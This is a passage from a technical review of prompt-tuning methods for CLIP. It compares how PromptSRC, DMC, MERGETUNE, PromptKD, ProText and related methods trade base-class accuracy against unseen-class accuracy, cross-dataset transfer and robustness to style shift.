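Holding the prompt close to the frozen model takes little extra computation. During training, each image must also pass through the frozen image encoder, but the text targets are computed only once. Ten epochs on SUN397 took 13.1 minutes with PromptSRC, 12.0 with independent prompts and 10.1 with CoOp, all on one A100 graphics card. At test time, the frozen copy is not needed, and PromptSRC is as fast as independent prompts, at 1,380 images per second. The training times in the TCP paper are much less favourable to PromptSRC, perhaps because the two groups used different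 batch sizes.

### Does the tuned model inherit CLIP's mistakes?

In *Divergence-Enhanced Knowledge-Guided Context Optimization for Visual-Language Prompt Tuning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that KgCoOp and similar methods could preserve CLIP's errors by keeping the model close to CLIP. They argue that the penalty biases prompts towards the pretraining data, especially when the new task looks very different from that data, and they cite KgCoOp's lower accuracy on base classes as a sign of this bias.

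In the ProGrad paper, Zhu and colleagues collected the test images that CoOp classified correctly and ProGrad did not. Zero-shot CLIP was also wrong on a large share of them, and that share grew with the number of training images. The best strength for the constraint depended on the dataset. On OxfordPets, where CLIP is already accurate, removing the whole conflicting component of the gradient (λ = 1) worked best at every number of shots. On DTD with 16 shots, λ = 0.9 was better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DTD's texture photographs differ too much from typical internet images for CLIP to be a reliable guide.

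They also trained a prompt on the full labelled dataset and used its predictions, instead of zero-shot CLIP's, to decide which updates to block. Accuracy improved, which suggests that part of the problem is the quality of the predictions used as the target. The method is impractical, because someone with the full dataset would not need few-shot learning.

Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for ProGrad. They derive upper bounds on the error of ProGrad and CoOp, and CoOp's bound is at least twice as large if the gap between the pretraining data and the new task is small. This doesn't answer the objection, which concerns tasks where the gap is large. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

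PromptSRC's results on individual datasets help to show when the constraint pays off. The table gives accuracy on unseen classes for zero-shot CLIP, for independent prompts, and for the same prompts with the consistency losses but without PromptSRC's other additions:

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Independent prompts | With consistency losses | Gain from the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 36.29 | 25.23 | 35.60 | +10.37 |
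| DTD | 59.90 | 56.20 | 61.90 | +5.70 |
| UCF101 | 77.50 | 74.17 | 79.73 | +5.56 |
| Flowers102 | 77.80 | 72.10 | 76.90 | +4.80 |
| SUN397 | 75.35 | 75.50 | 78.70 | +3.20 |
| EuroSAT | 64.05 | 67.83 | 69.30 | +1.47 |

The losses help most where tuning had done the most damage, as on FGVCAircraft. CLIP recognises aircraft poorly, but the unconstrained prompts did much worse, so staying close to CLIP still helped. On EuroSAT, the unconstrained prompts already beat CLIP, and the losses raised accuracy on unseen classes by only 1.5 points while lowering it on the base classes by 3.7 (from 96.73% to 93.07%). The harmonic mean of the two accuracies (H) fell slightly, from 79.74 to 79.45.

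However, the constrained model can exceed CLIP's accuracy. With the consistency losses, it is more than two points better than zero-shot CLIP on UCF101 and 3.4 points better on SUN397, where it also outperforms the unconstrained prompts. Small movements away from CLIP can evidently correct some of its errors on unseen classes. The objection therefore holds only when the constraint is too tight or the target is too poor.

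Several newer methods keep the penalty but change the target. *Hierarchical Cross-modal Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the hand-written text prompts with detailed class descriptions from a language model. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) uses short phrases describing concepts related to each class. Richer descriptions may give a better target than a bare class name, but CLIP's text encoder still processes them, so the encoder's errors remain. Other methods use PromptSRC's approach with little change. *AttriPrompt* (2025), for example, adopts its L1 penalty on text vectors.

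### Looser constraints

PromptSRC compares every tuned vector with its own frozen counterpart. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-OT*, argue that this is too strict and that it is enough to preserve the overall arrangement of the vectors. For each training example i, they join the image vector and the text vector of its class into one long vector xᵢ, and do the same for the frozen model. A point-by-point penalty is the average cost c(xᵢ, xᵢ^frozen), where c is a distance such as the squared difference. Their method uses optimal transport instead, a way of measuring the cheapest rearrangement of one set of points into another:

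penalty = min over γ of Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ · c(xᵢ, xⱼ^frozen)

γᵢⱼ is how much of tuned example i is matched with frozen example j. These values cannot be negative, and with n examples, each row and each column must add up to 1/n.

Suppose the frozen vectors of two examples lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and tuning moves the first to 0.9 and the second to 0.1. The point-by-point penalty, measured as the mean squared distance, is 0.81. Optimal transport can match each tuned vector with the other example's frozen vector, so its penalty is 0.01.

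Such an exchange is harmless if both images show the same class, but it could be a serious error if they don't. Joining the image and text vectors makes matches between different classes more expensive, because their text vectors differ. This may explain why the joint version did better than one that applied optimal transport to images and text separately. Chen and colleagues compared these versions with point-by-point penalties on the same deep prompts, without template averaging or prompt averaging:

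| Constraint | Base | Unseen | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.20 | 71.21 | 77.16 |
| Squared distance, point by point | 84.20 | 74.68 | 79.16 |
| PromptSRC's consistency losses | 84.41 | 74.89 | 79.37 |
| Optimal transport, images and text separately | 84.50 | 75.48 | 79.74 |
| Optimal transport, joint vectors | 84.81 | 76.25 | 80.30 |

Each of these constraints improves accuracy on unseen classes by at least 3.4 points. The choice between them matters less, since the best and worst differ by about 1.6 points.

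Both encoders need the constraint. In the same set-up, optimal transport on the text vectors alone raised accuracy on unseen classes by only 0.54 points, and on the image vectors alone by 1.73. Using it on both together, with transport applied separately to each, raised accuracy by 4.27 points, considerably more than the two individual gains combined. CLIP classifies by comparing image vectors with text vectors, so keeping one set close to the frozen model helps little if the other can still drift.

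Chen and colleagues prove that any prompt that satisfies the point-by-point constraint also satisfies their optimal transport constraint at the same tolerance. Optimal transport uses the matching with the smallest total distance, and matching each example with itself is one of the possible matchings, so the optimal transport distance can't be larger than the point-by-point distance. They see this as an advantage because it allows more solutions during training. But the extra solutions can be bad as well as good, and optimal transport is also a weaker penalty at the same λ. The squared-distance version in the table used the λ that worked well for optimal transport, so a smaller λ might have narrowed the gap.

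Prompt-OT's published averages are higher than those of the full PromptSRC by 0.55 points on base classes and 0.15 on unseen ones. Without EuroSAT, the lead on unseen classes falls to less than 0.05 points, and PromptSRC is better on ImageNet and FGVCAircraft. Prompt-OT's main advantages are therefore its accuracy on base classes and its simpler design, which needs neither the 60 templates nor prompt averaging.

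Chen and colleagues also varied λ. As the constraint became stronger, accuracy on base classes fell, while accuracy on unseen classes rose and then fell. The best prompt for unseen classes was therefore some distance from CLIP, which is consistent with PromptSRC beating zero-shot CLIP.

Li and colleagues loosen the constraint differently, keeping KgCoOp's penalty but adding a term that discourages the learned class vectors from copying the similarities among CLIP's own. If CLIP places two kinds of flower close together, for example, the new term pushes their learned vectors apart. Adding this term to TCP raised accuracy from 84.13% to 84.96% on base classes and from 75.36% to 76.38% on unseen classes. They also lowered the weight of the original penalty from 8 to 6, so the gain may come partly from that change.

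This result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that pushing similar base classes apart reduces accuracy on unseen ones. Both results may hold if the remaining penalty keeps the vectors from moving far enough to reduce that accuracy, but Li and colleagues' comparison with TCP does not test this explanation.

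## Can a model gain on its training classes without losing on unseen ones?

A model can improve on zero-shot CLIP for both its training classes and unseen ones. PromptSRC is about 15 points more accurate on the base classes and 1.9 points more accurate on the unseen ones. It is less clear whether further gains on one group must lower accuracy on the other. PromptSRC and KgCoOp both train a single set of prompts to classify the base classes and stay close to CLIP. Marouf and colleagues argue that the conflict between these aims limits such methods, whatever form the penalty for moving away from CLIP takes. Their method, Decoupled Mode Connectivity (DMC), trains a separate prompt for each aim. Other methods improve accuracy further by using resources that the standard test does not provide, such as a larger model or photographs of the unseen classes.

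### Do the two aims conflict?

Marouf and colleagues took prompts already trained with cross-entropy and a closeness penalty like KgCoOp's. They then computed the gradients of the two terms over the whole training set. The cosine between these gradients is 1 if both terms favour the same change to the prompt and −1 if they favour opposite changes:

| Dataset | Prompts that started from CoOp | Prompts that started from KgCoOp |
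|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.96 | −0.92 |
| Food101 | −0.78 | −0.53 |
| Caltech101 | −0.72 | −0.29 |
| OxfordPets | −0.21 | −0.58 |

The two terms conflict in all eight cases, but almost any prompt trained on a sum of two losses would show this. Training converges where the total gradient is zero, so

∇L_CE = −λ∇R

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, R the penalty and λ its weight. At such a point the gradients are exactly opposite and the cosine is −1. The measured values are milder because training stopped before exact convergence and the loss had a third term. They confirm that the penalty still affects the prompt, but they don't reveal how much accuracy it costs. The size of the conflict also did not predict how much DMC would help (the correlation was −0.05).

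The paper's stationarity lemma follows from the same equation. Once training has converged, to a first approximation, no small change to the prompt can lower both the cross-entropy and the penalty. If neither gradient is zero, neither term is at its minimum. For example, suppose the prompt is a single number θ, the cross-entropy is (θ − 1)² and the penalty is θ². With equal weights, training ends at θ = 0.5, where both terms are 0.25. Changing λ moves θ towards 0 or 1, which lowers one term and raises the other.

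The lemma concerns losses, and neither term measures accuracy on unseen classes. PromptSRC's consistency losses, for example, raised that accuracy without lowering the average on base classes. The lemma also covers only small changes, so a different starting point or a more flexible prompt could still lead to a better compromise. Marouf and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove two prompts do better than one. They would do no better in the one-number example, because even if two separate numbers reached 1 and 0, the classifier would have to use a mixture of them, and a single number could have taken that value too. Any advantage has to come from the many dimensions of an actual prompt, where the path between two prompts can pass through better classifiers than the single prompt finds.

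To test whether a single prompt could work well with a better loss, Marouf and colleagues tried seven changes to the loss on Caltech101 and Flowers102, using one random seed. The best change for Caltech101 raised the harmonic mean H by 0.40 points there but lowered it by 2.37 on Flowers102. The best gain on Flowers102 was 0.36. Adjusting only λ raised H by 0.22 points on Caltech101 and 0.26 on Flowers102, while DMC gained 0.86 on Flowers102 under the same conditions.

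This modestly supports a limit on short text prompts, but not on every method with one set of prompts. The mean of the eleven datasets' H values is 79.8 for PromptSRC and 77.2 for DMC starting from CoOp.

### MERGETUNE: training a finished prompt further

DMC extends *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which takes a finished prompt, such as CoOp's, and continues training it to recover what tuning damaged. MERGETUNE relies on linear mode connectivity, which two trained models have if every model on the straight line between them also has a low loss.

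Ideally, the new model would have two such lines. One would lead to CoOp, with a low loss on the base classes, and the other to CLIP, with a low loss on CLIP's pretraining data. Those data are not public, so Wang and colleagues approximate the second requirement. They assume that CLIP sits at a minimum of its pretraining loss and that this loss rises equally fast in all directions. The requirement then reduces to staying close to CLIP:

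L = L_CE(w) + λ‖w − w_CLIP‖² + β · average over α of L_CE(w_CoOp + α(w − w_CoOp))

Here w contains the new class vectors, and α runs from 0 to 1. The second term is KgCoOp's penalty, and Wang and colleagues note that MERGETUNE becomes KgCoOp when β = 0. The third term is new and requires mixtures of the old and new class vectors to classify the base classes well.

They applied the method to CoOp, KgCoOp and the adapter method MMA:

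| Starting point | Base, before → after | Unseen, before → after | H, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.69 → 80.82 | 63.22 → 73.97 | 71.66 → 77.24 |
| KgCoOp | 80.73 → 81.85 | 73.61 → 74.46 | 77.01 → 77.98 |
| MMA | 83.20 → 84.27 | 76.80 → 76.94 | 79.87 → 80.44 |

The 5.6-point gain over CoOp is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against the unusually low CoOp result from the CoCoOp paper, and KgCoOp reaches almost the same H with its penalty alone. The smaller gain over KgCoOp is more relevant here because accuracy rises on both training and unseen classes, so a single prompt can evidently do better than KgCoOp on both.

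The extra training is necessary. Wang and colleagues also tried two standard ways of merging models without further training, and both lowered CoOp's H, TIES to 66.32 and DARE to 70.59.

### How DMC uses two prompts

DMC replaces the single prompt in MERGETUNE with two, which both start as copies of the finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompt. The specialisation prompt learns to classify the base classes, and the generalisation prompt learns to stay close to CLIP. If f_spec and f_gen are their class vectors, a mixture of the two is

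f_α = normalise(f_gen + α(f_spec − f_gen))

where "normalise" sets each class vector to length 1. DMC mixes the class vectors and not the prompts because the text encoder is nonlinear, so a straight line between two prompts would not give a straight line between two classifiers. The loss has four terms:

L = L_CE(f_spec) + 0.5 · VA(f_spec) + 8 · R(f_gen) + 4 · average over α of L_CE(f_α)

The first trains the specialisation prompt on the labels. The second, which Marouf and colleagues call the Visual Anchor, keeps that prompt's class probabilities similar to zero-shot CLIP's, using two differently cropped and recoloured copies of each image. The third is the closeness penalty, now applied only to the generalisation prompt. The fourth connects the two prompts by requiring every mixture of their class vectors to classify the base classes well. At each training step, DMC draws a random mixing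 weight α between 0 and 1 and computes the loss for that mixture.

The separation is therefore incomplete. When α is near 0, the fourth term is nearly the cross-entropy of the generalisation prompt, so training this prompt still involves a trade-off between fitting the labels and reducing the penalty. Training it this way is useful, since H fell by 2.5 points on Flowers102, 1.8 on StanfordCars and 7.4 on EuroSAT when Marouf and colleagues replaced the prompt with CLIP's fixed class vectors.

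At test time, α is always 0.20, so the mixture is 80% generalisation prompt and 20% specialisation prompt. With CoOp as the starting point, the two prompts' class vectors have an average cosine of 0.63, an angle of about 51°, and mixing them turns the generalisation prompt's vectors by only about 10°. The mixture needs computing only once per dataset, so classification is as fast as with one prompt.

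Choosing α by accuracy on the base classes alone would give a value too high for the unseen classes. Marouf and colleagues chose 0.20 using both the base and unseen classes of Flowers102 and Caltech101, which they also include in their averages. The choice probably matters little. On eight other datasets, H with α = 0.20 was on average only 0.18 points lower than with the best α for each dataset, and most other pairs of datasets would have led to a similar choice.

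### Is DMC better than MERGETUNE?

Marouf and colleagues ran DMC and MERGETUNE three times on each of eleven datasets. Starting from CoOp, DMC raised average H by 0.78 points over MERGETUNE, from 76.45 to 77.23, and did better on nine datasets. Starting from KgCoOp, it raised average H by 0.33 points, from 76.43 to 76.76, and did better on eight. Nearly half of the KgCoOp gain comes from DTD, where MERGETUNE's results varied by 2.8 points between runs.

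The comparison also depends on how well they reproduced MERGETUNE. These are the average H values over the ten datasets other than ImageNet:

| Starting point | MERGETUNE, published by Wang and colleagues | MERGETUNE, run by Marouf and colleagues | DMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| KgCoOp | 78.2 | 76.8 | 77.1 |

Compared with the published results, DMC's lead shrinks to 0.3 points when it starts from CoOp, and it is about a point behind when it starts from KgCoOp. Differences in training set-up may explain this, but on current evidence the second prompt has no clear advantage.

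Marouf and colleagues also report that DMC, starting from CoOp, beats MERGETUNE on both base and unseen classes on nine datasets. That comparison favours DMC because it uses the best of three DMC runs. The table says its MERGETUNE figures are also the best of three, but they match the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues published. Better evidence comes from Caltech101, SUN397, UCF101 and EuroSAT, where Marouf and colleagues averaged three runs and varied α. On all four datasets, some DMC mixtures were more accurate than the team's own MERGETUNE runs on both base and unseen classes.

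Without the closeness penalty, DMC did worse than MERGETUNE on all four datasets tested, because both prompts specialised in the base classes. A second prompt alone is therefore not enough. To check whether extra parameters explain the gain, the DMC paper also trained a CoOp prompt with 16 context vectors, which has twice as many parameters as DMC's two prompts together. DMC's H was 1.1 to 5.1 points higher than this prompt's on four datasets. But the larger CoOp prompt also lacked a closeness penalty, so a larger MERGETUNE prompt would have been a better test.

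### When the two prompts coincide

DMC can help only if its two sets of class vectors differ, since otherwise every mixture of them is the same classifier. With MMA, the two sets were nearly identical. DMC trained two copies of MMA's adapters, but the cosine between their class vectors averaged 0.996 and exceeded 0.99 on nine of the ten datasets measured.

DMC still scored 0.58 points higher than the researchers' own MERGETUNE runs on MMA, but the mixing is very unlikely to be the reason. Parts of the method no longer helped. Across four datasets, adding the closeness penalty lowered H in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 3.25 points, and made no difference in the eighth. The Visual Anchor changed H by at most 0.06 points.

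Making one set of adapters ten times stronger reduced the cosine to 0.95 on Flowers102 and raised H from 76.37 to 79.18. Making it a hundred times stronger reduced the cosine to 0.78, but H fell to 73.78 because the adapters overfitted the base classes. The two classifiers therefore have to differ, and each has to be good at its own task.

All of these results are well below the published H of 85.48 for MMA alone on Flowers102, and Wang and colleagues found that MERGETUNE improved MMA on average. The low scores may therefore reflect a problem with this implementation as well as a limit of the method.

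### A larger teacher and unlabelled images

*PromptKD* (2024) works outside the few-shot setting, training a small CLIP model to imitate a larger one. According to *The Professor* (Algadhi, Alzuhair and colleagues, 2026), the large model, or teacher, is a ViT-L/14 tuned with PromptSRC, and the student is the usual ViT-B/16. PromptKD stores the tuned teacher's class vectors for both models to use. Both models then process the same unlabelled images, and training adjusts the student's prompts until its class probabilities resemble the teacher's. A small added network fits the student's image vectors to the teacher's class vectors.

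*Improving Zero-shot Generalization of Learned Prompts via Unsupervised Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which introduces a related method, states that PromptKD uses the entire training set, including images of both base and new classes. The student therefore trains on unlabelled images of the "unseen" classes, with the teacher's predictions in place of labels. It also trains on far more than 16 images per class where the dataset has them.

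PromptKD scores 86.96% on base classes and 80.73% on unseen ones, for an H of 83.73. PromptSRC reaches an H of 79.97 with the same size of model at test time and only the labelled base images. PromptKD's lead on unseen classes exceeds eight points on StanfordCars, DTD and EuroSAT. PromptKD is therefore attractive for someone with a large collection of unlabelled photographs, but these results do not show how well a prompt generalises to classes absent from tuning.

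These scores combine the benefit of the teacher with that of the extra images, but Algadhi and colleagues varied the teacher while keeping the images the same. They added a second teacher, a version of EVA-CLIP without further tuning, and gave each teacher more weight when it was more confident. H rose by 0.16 points on Caltech101 and 0.62 on UCF101, but by 5.78 on EuroSAT. A better teacher can therefore make a large difference on unusual images, even when the student trains on the same images as before.

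### Class descriptions from language models

Descriptions written by a language model are a milder form of outside help. The model needs only a class name to write them, so they are available even for a class without images. But they may contain facts about a class's appearance that a prompt such as "a photo of a {class}" leaves out, so methods that use them have an advantage over methods that use only names.

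CoPrompt (2024) uses such descriptions and keeps the tuned model consistent with frozen CLIP. It scores 84.00% on base classes and 77.23% on unseen ones, for an H of 80.48. It is 1.1 points better than PromptSRC on unseen classes and 0.3 points worse on base classes.

ATPrompt (2025) uses a language model to choose attributes, which it adds to the prompt. It raises CoOp's accuracy on unseen classes from 63.22% to 68.04% without changing its accuracy on base classes, but ordinary CoOp reaches about 70% on unseen classes when trained for only ten epochs. Combined with PromptKD, ATPrompt adds 1.1 points on unseen classes, and 83% of that gain comes from one dataset, EuroSAT.

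*CAPT* (Shao, Gao et al., 2026) reports much larger improvements. The method records which classes CLIP confuses, such as terriers with bulldogs, and a language model then describes what these classes share and how they differ. CAPT also retrieves similar misclassified images and combines the image and text information in a small network. It scores 87.41% on base classes and 80.90% on unseen ones. The paper gives an H of 83.90, although the harmonic mean of these two averages is 84.03.

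CAPT slightly outperforms PromptKD on both groups of classes. It is unclear why CAPT gains so much on unseen classes. Its record of confusions appears to come from training images, which would not show confusions among unseen classes. The descriptions may supply the missing knowledge, but CoPrompt gained much less from a language model.

### Results by the information used

A single ranking would mix methods that solve different problems. The table therefore groups recent results by the information behind them, with PromptSRC, CoPrompt and PromptKD as older reference points:

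| Information used | Method | Base | Unseen | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled base images and class names | PromptSRC (2023) | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| | MMRL (2025), as rerun in 2026 | 85.51 | 75.33 | 80.10 |
| | 2SFS (2025) | 85.55 | 75.48 | 80.20 |
| | MMA with MERGETUNE (2026) | 84.27 | 76.94 | 80.44 |
| | Skip Tuning (2025) | 85.04 | 77.53 | 81.11 |
| | ProCAP (2026) | 85.43 | 77.61 | 81.33 |
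| The same, plus a segmentation model | MMRL with FVG-PT (2026) | 86.1 | 76.06 | 80.75 |
| The same, plus text from a language model | CoPrompt (2024) | 84.00 | 77.23 | 80.48 |
| | CAPT (2026) | 87.41 | 80.90 | 83.90 |
| A larger teacher and unlabelled images of all classes | PromptKD (2024) | 86.96 | 80.73 | 83.73 |
| | PromptKD with MERGETUNE (2026) | 87.23 | 81.17 | 84.09 |
| The same, plus attributes from a language model | PromptKD with ATPrompt (2025) | 87.05 | 81.82 | 84.35 |

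MMRL adds about five million trainable parameters inside CLIP's encoders. Its result here comes from *FVG-PT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained all its methods for ten epochs at the same learning rate. PromptSRC's H was 77.24 under these conditions, well below its published 79.97, so MMRL may also do better with its own settings.

FVG-PT uses a segmentation model to find the main object in each image and trains small adapters that increase attention to it. When Li, Wang and colleagues added these adapters to CoOp, accuracy rose from 80.94% to 82.40% on the base classes but fell from 70.03% to 63.45% on the unseen ones. To fix this, they gave the unseen classes a separate branch without the adapters, which mixes CoOp's predictions with zero-shot CLIP's. Accuracy on those classes rose to 73.62%.

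FVG-PT therefore gains on both groups by using a different classifier for each, so it needs each image's group before it can classify the image. The standard test provides this information because it scores the two groups separately, but a user with a mixed collection of photographs would not have it. Some other methods in the table, including 2SFS and MMRL, also treat the two groups differently at test time.

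ProCAP has the highest H among the methods that use only labelled base images and class names. It leads Skip Tuning, which adapts CLIP by limiting how gradients propagate through the model, by only 0.22 points. This is about the same as ProCAP's spread between runs (0.24 points for H averaged over the datasets).

Abbas and colleagues built ProCAP on MaPLe, which puts prompts in both the text and image encoders. Attention layers let the text and image prompts influence each other. During training, ProCAP draws each prompt vector at random from a learned distribution, which should discourage overfitting. At test time, it uses the mean of that distribution. An additional loss brings images closer to the text vectors of their classes.

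It is unclear how much these ideas explain the result. On four datasets, ProCAP's average H was 5.4 points higher than that of a MaPLe-style model, but removing any one component lowered it by less than a point, and these drops add up to only 3.2 points. The components may partly substitute for one another, or the training settings may account for much of the improvement. For example, ProCAP trains for 50 epochs and MaPLe for five.

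EuroSAT again strongly influences the average. ProCAP beats PromptSRC by an average of 1.2 points on base classes and 1.5 on unseen ones, but these leads fall to 0.8 and 0.6 without EuroSAT. On ImageNet, ProCAP is slightly worse than PromptSRC on both groups.

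## What happens when the dataset or the style of the images changes?

In the test on unseen classes, the new classes come from the same dataset as the training images. Cross-dataset transfer and domain generalisation differ more from the training data, because they apply a prompt tuned on ImageNet to ten other datasets and to four variants of ImageNet, respectively. Tuning on ImageNet clearly helps with new image styles, but on other datasets it adds little or nothing to a well-chosen hand-written prompt.

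### Does an ImageNet prompt work on other datasets?

Zhou and colleagues report that CoCoOp, which adjusts its prompt to each image, averages 65.74% accuracy on the ten datasets, compared with 63.88% for CoOp. They left out zero-shot CLIP, so the comparison shows which learned prompt transfers better but not whether either outperforms CLIP without a learned prompt. Khattak and colleagues also left out zero-shot CLIP when they added MaPLe and PromptSRC to the comparison.

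The missing average is 65.15%, according to *Learning to Prompt with Text Only Supervision for Vision-Language Models* (2024). That is for hand-written prompts with a hint about the dataset, such as "a type of flower". With the plain prompt "a photo of a {class}" for every dataset, zero-shot CLIP averages 63.58%, and with the averaged text vectors of 80 general templates, 64.59%. The table also shows four of the ten datasets:

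| Prompt | FGVCAircraft | DTD | EuroSAT | SUN397 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, plain | 23.67 | 44.27 | 42.01 | 62.59 | 63.58 |
| Hand-written, 80 averaged | 23.22 | 45.04 | 50.42 | 65.63 | 64.59 |
| Hand-written, with a hint | 24.90 | 44.56 | 47.84 | 62.59 | 65.15 |
| CoOp | 18.47 | 41.92 | 46.39 | 64.15 | 63.88 |
| CoCoOp | 22.94 | 45.73 | 45.37 | 67.36 | 65.74 |
| MaPLe | 24.74 | 46.49 | 48.06 | 67.01 | 66.30 |
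| PromptSRC | 23.90 | 46.87 | 45.50 | 67.10 | 65.81 |

Whether tuning helped depends on the baseline. All four learned prompts beat the plain prompt, CoOp by 0.3 points and MaPLe by 2.7. CoOp scores 1.3 points lower than the prompts with hints, while the other three score 0.6 to 1.2 points higher.

The plain prompt is arguably the fairer baseline, because a prompt tuned on ImageNet contains no hint about the new dataset either. But someone who wants to classify flowers knows that they are flowers and can easily add "a type of flower" to the prompt. Compared with that prompt, tuning on 16,000 labelled ImageNet images improves accuracy by about one point at best.

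Much of that point comes from SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where CoCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC gain more than four points. On the other nine datasets, their average lead over the prompts with hints is only 0.1 points for CoCoOp, 0.2 for PromptSRC and 0.8 for MaPLe. The hand-written prompt for SUN397 is "a photo of a {class}", with no hint. This wording seems to work poorly for scenes, since averaging 80 templates instead adds three points.

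### Aircraft, textures and satellite images

Zhou and colleagues single out FGVCAircraft and DTD for their specialised classes, which are far from ImageNet's, and accuracy on both stays well below 50%. Zero-shot CLIP also scores below 50% on both, so the low scores mostly reflect CLIP's limited ability to recognise aircraft and textures. The change from zero-shot CLIP is more informative and differs between the two datasets.

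On FGVCAircraft, all four learned prompts do worse than the hand-written prompt with a hint. CoOp loses 6.4 points, half of its total deficit across the ten datasets. The classes are model variants such as "737-700", and a context tuned on ordinary nouns is unlikely to suit such names. On DTD, CoOp loses 2.6 points, but the other three methods gain between 1.2 and 2.3. Textures are hardly closer to ImageNet's objects than aircraft are, so distance from the training data does not predict the result very well.

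Accuracy on EuroSAT depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The three hand-written baselines range from 42% to 50%, and all four learned prompts fall inside that range, so the ranking among them means little. Tuning on a few images from EuroSAT itself helps far more than any of these prompts. PromptSRC reaches 92% after tuning on 160 EuroSAT images (16 per class), compared with 45.5% after tuning on 16,000 ImageNet images.

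ImageNet is probably a favourable dataset to transfer from, because its classes are varied. A prompt tuned on a narrow dataset can lower accuracy on other datasets much more. With the ResNet-50 encoder, CoOp tuned on DTD's textures classifies 33.41% of Flowers102 images correctly, while a hand-written prompt gets 61.75%.

### Learning a prompt from text alone

The images may not even be necessary. *Learning to Prompt with Text Only Supervision for Vision-Language Models* introduces ProText, which learns its prompts without any. For each ImageNet class, the language model GPT-3 writes descriptions of what the class looks like, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into vectors. ProText then trains deep text prompts so that "a photo of a {class}" gives nearly the same vector as a description:

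L = (1/d) · ‖g_p − g‖²

Here g_p is the class vector with the learned prompts, g is the vector of the description, and d is their length. The prompts should learn to add the kind of visual detail that the descriptions contain. At test time, they work with any new class name, without a description from GPT-3.

ProText averages 67.23% on the ten datasets. It beats MaPLe on nine of them and trails it by 0.02 points on FGVCAircraft. On ImageNet itself, it reaches only 69.80%, less than any of the four methods tuned on images. This suggests that much of what prompts learn from ImageNet's images helps mainly on ImageNet.

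However, ProText's 0.9-point lead over MaPLe may come from the hints it adds at test time, such as "a type of flower", which raise zero-shot CLIP's average by 1.6 points. The comparison with zero-shot CLIP is cleaner because both use the hints, and ProText scores 2.1 points higher.

### New styles of the same classes

When the classes stay the same, tuning on images is more useful. All four methods beat zero-shot CLIP on each of the four ImageNet variants. The table compares their gains on ImageNet with their average gains on the variants. The last row shows the 80 averaged templates, which need no training:

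| Prompt | ImageNet | Variants | Gain on ImageNet | Gain on variants | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, plain | 66.73 | 57.18 | | | |
| CoOp | 71.51 | 59.28 | 4.78 | 2.10 | 0.44 |
| CoCoOp | 71.02 | 59.91 | 4.29 | 2.73 | 0.64 |
| MaPLe | 70.72 | 60.27 | 3.99 | 3.09 | 0.77 |
| PromptSRC | 71.27 | 60.65 | 4.54 | 3.47 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written, 80 averaged | 68.34 | 59.42 | 1.61 | 2.24 | 1.39 |

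A ratio of 1 would mean that prompt tuning improved accuracy on the other images as much as on ImageNet. CoOp keeps less than half of its gain, so most of what it learned is specific to ImageNet's photographs. MaPLe and PromptSRC keep about three quarters.

Tuned prompts are more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on unfamiliar images, but they also lose more accuracy when the images change, so whether they are more robust depends on which measure is used. From ImageNet to its variants, accuracy drops by 9.6 points for zero-shot CLIP, 10.6 for PromptSRC and 12.2 for CoOp.

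The ratio is a crude measure, because a point of accuracy is not equally hard to gain on every dataset, and two of the variants cover only 200 classes. Comparing the share of zero-shot CLIP's errors that each method removes gives the same ranking. CoOp and PromptSRC each remove about 14% on ImageNet, but on the variants CoOp removes 5% and PromptSRC 8%.

Style does not explain all of the lost gain. Even on ImageNetV2, the mildest shift, CoOp keeps only 70% of its gain and PromptSRC keeps 78%.

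CoOp gains 3.4 points on ImageNetV2 but only 1.3 on the artworks of ImageNet-R, whereas PromptSRC gains between 3.1 and 3.8 points on all four ImageNet variants. PromptSRC's constraint, which keeps the tuned model close to CLIP, probably helps. Khattak and colleagues also used fewer prompts for the tests on new datasets and image styles, placing them in the first three layers of each encoder instead of the first nine.

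The averaged templates use no training images, yet they beat CoOp on the variants. On ImageNet-R, they score 77.65%, almost the same as PromptSRC's 77.80%. The template list includes wordings such as "art of the {class}" and "the origami {class}", so it covers some of the styles in that dataset. PromptSRC's lead over the templates is largest on ImageNetV2, where the images look most like the training images. It leads by 2.5 points there, 1.3 on the sketches, 1.0 on ImageNet-A and 0.15 on ImageNet-R.

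Gains from text carry over almost completely to the ImageNet variants. ProText improves on zero-shot CLIP by 3.5 points on ImageNet and by 3.3 on the variants, where its average accuracy is 60.45%. CuPL, which averages the vectors of GPT-3's descriptions for each class, reaches 60.01% on the variants. A description of a dog applies to a drawing about as well as to a photograph, so it contains less that could be specific to ImageNet.

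The two tests can be compared by measuring gains over the plain hand-written prompt. CoOp gains 4.8 points on ImageNet, 2.1 when the style changes and 0.3 when the dataset changes. PromptSRC gains 4.5, 3.5 and 2.2. New class names therefore seem to reduce a tuned prompt's gains more than new styles do, although the datasets also differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

### When the background changes

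Familiar classes can change in context as well as style. An aircraft might appear on a runway in the training images and in the sky at test time. The DOSCO benchmark (short for "domain shift in context") tests this with seven datasets of objects, aircraft, human actions and other subjects. A neural network trained to recognise places automatically detects the context of each image, and the test images come from contexts absent from training.

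Zhou and colleagues used the DOSCO-2k version, which has 1,600 training images and 400 validation images per dataset. Unlike in the ImageNet tests, they tuned a separate prompt for each dataset and chose the training checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The averages for four versions of CLIP were:

| Image encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
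| ResNet-101 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

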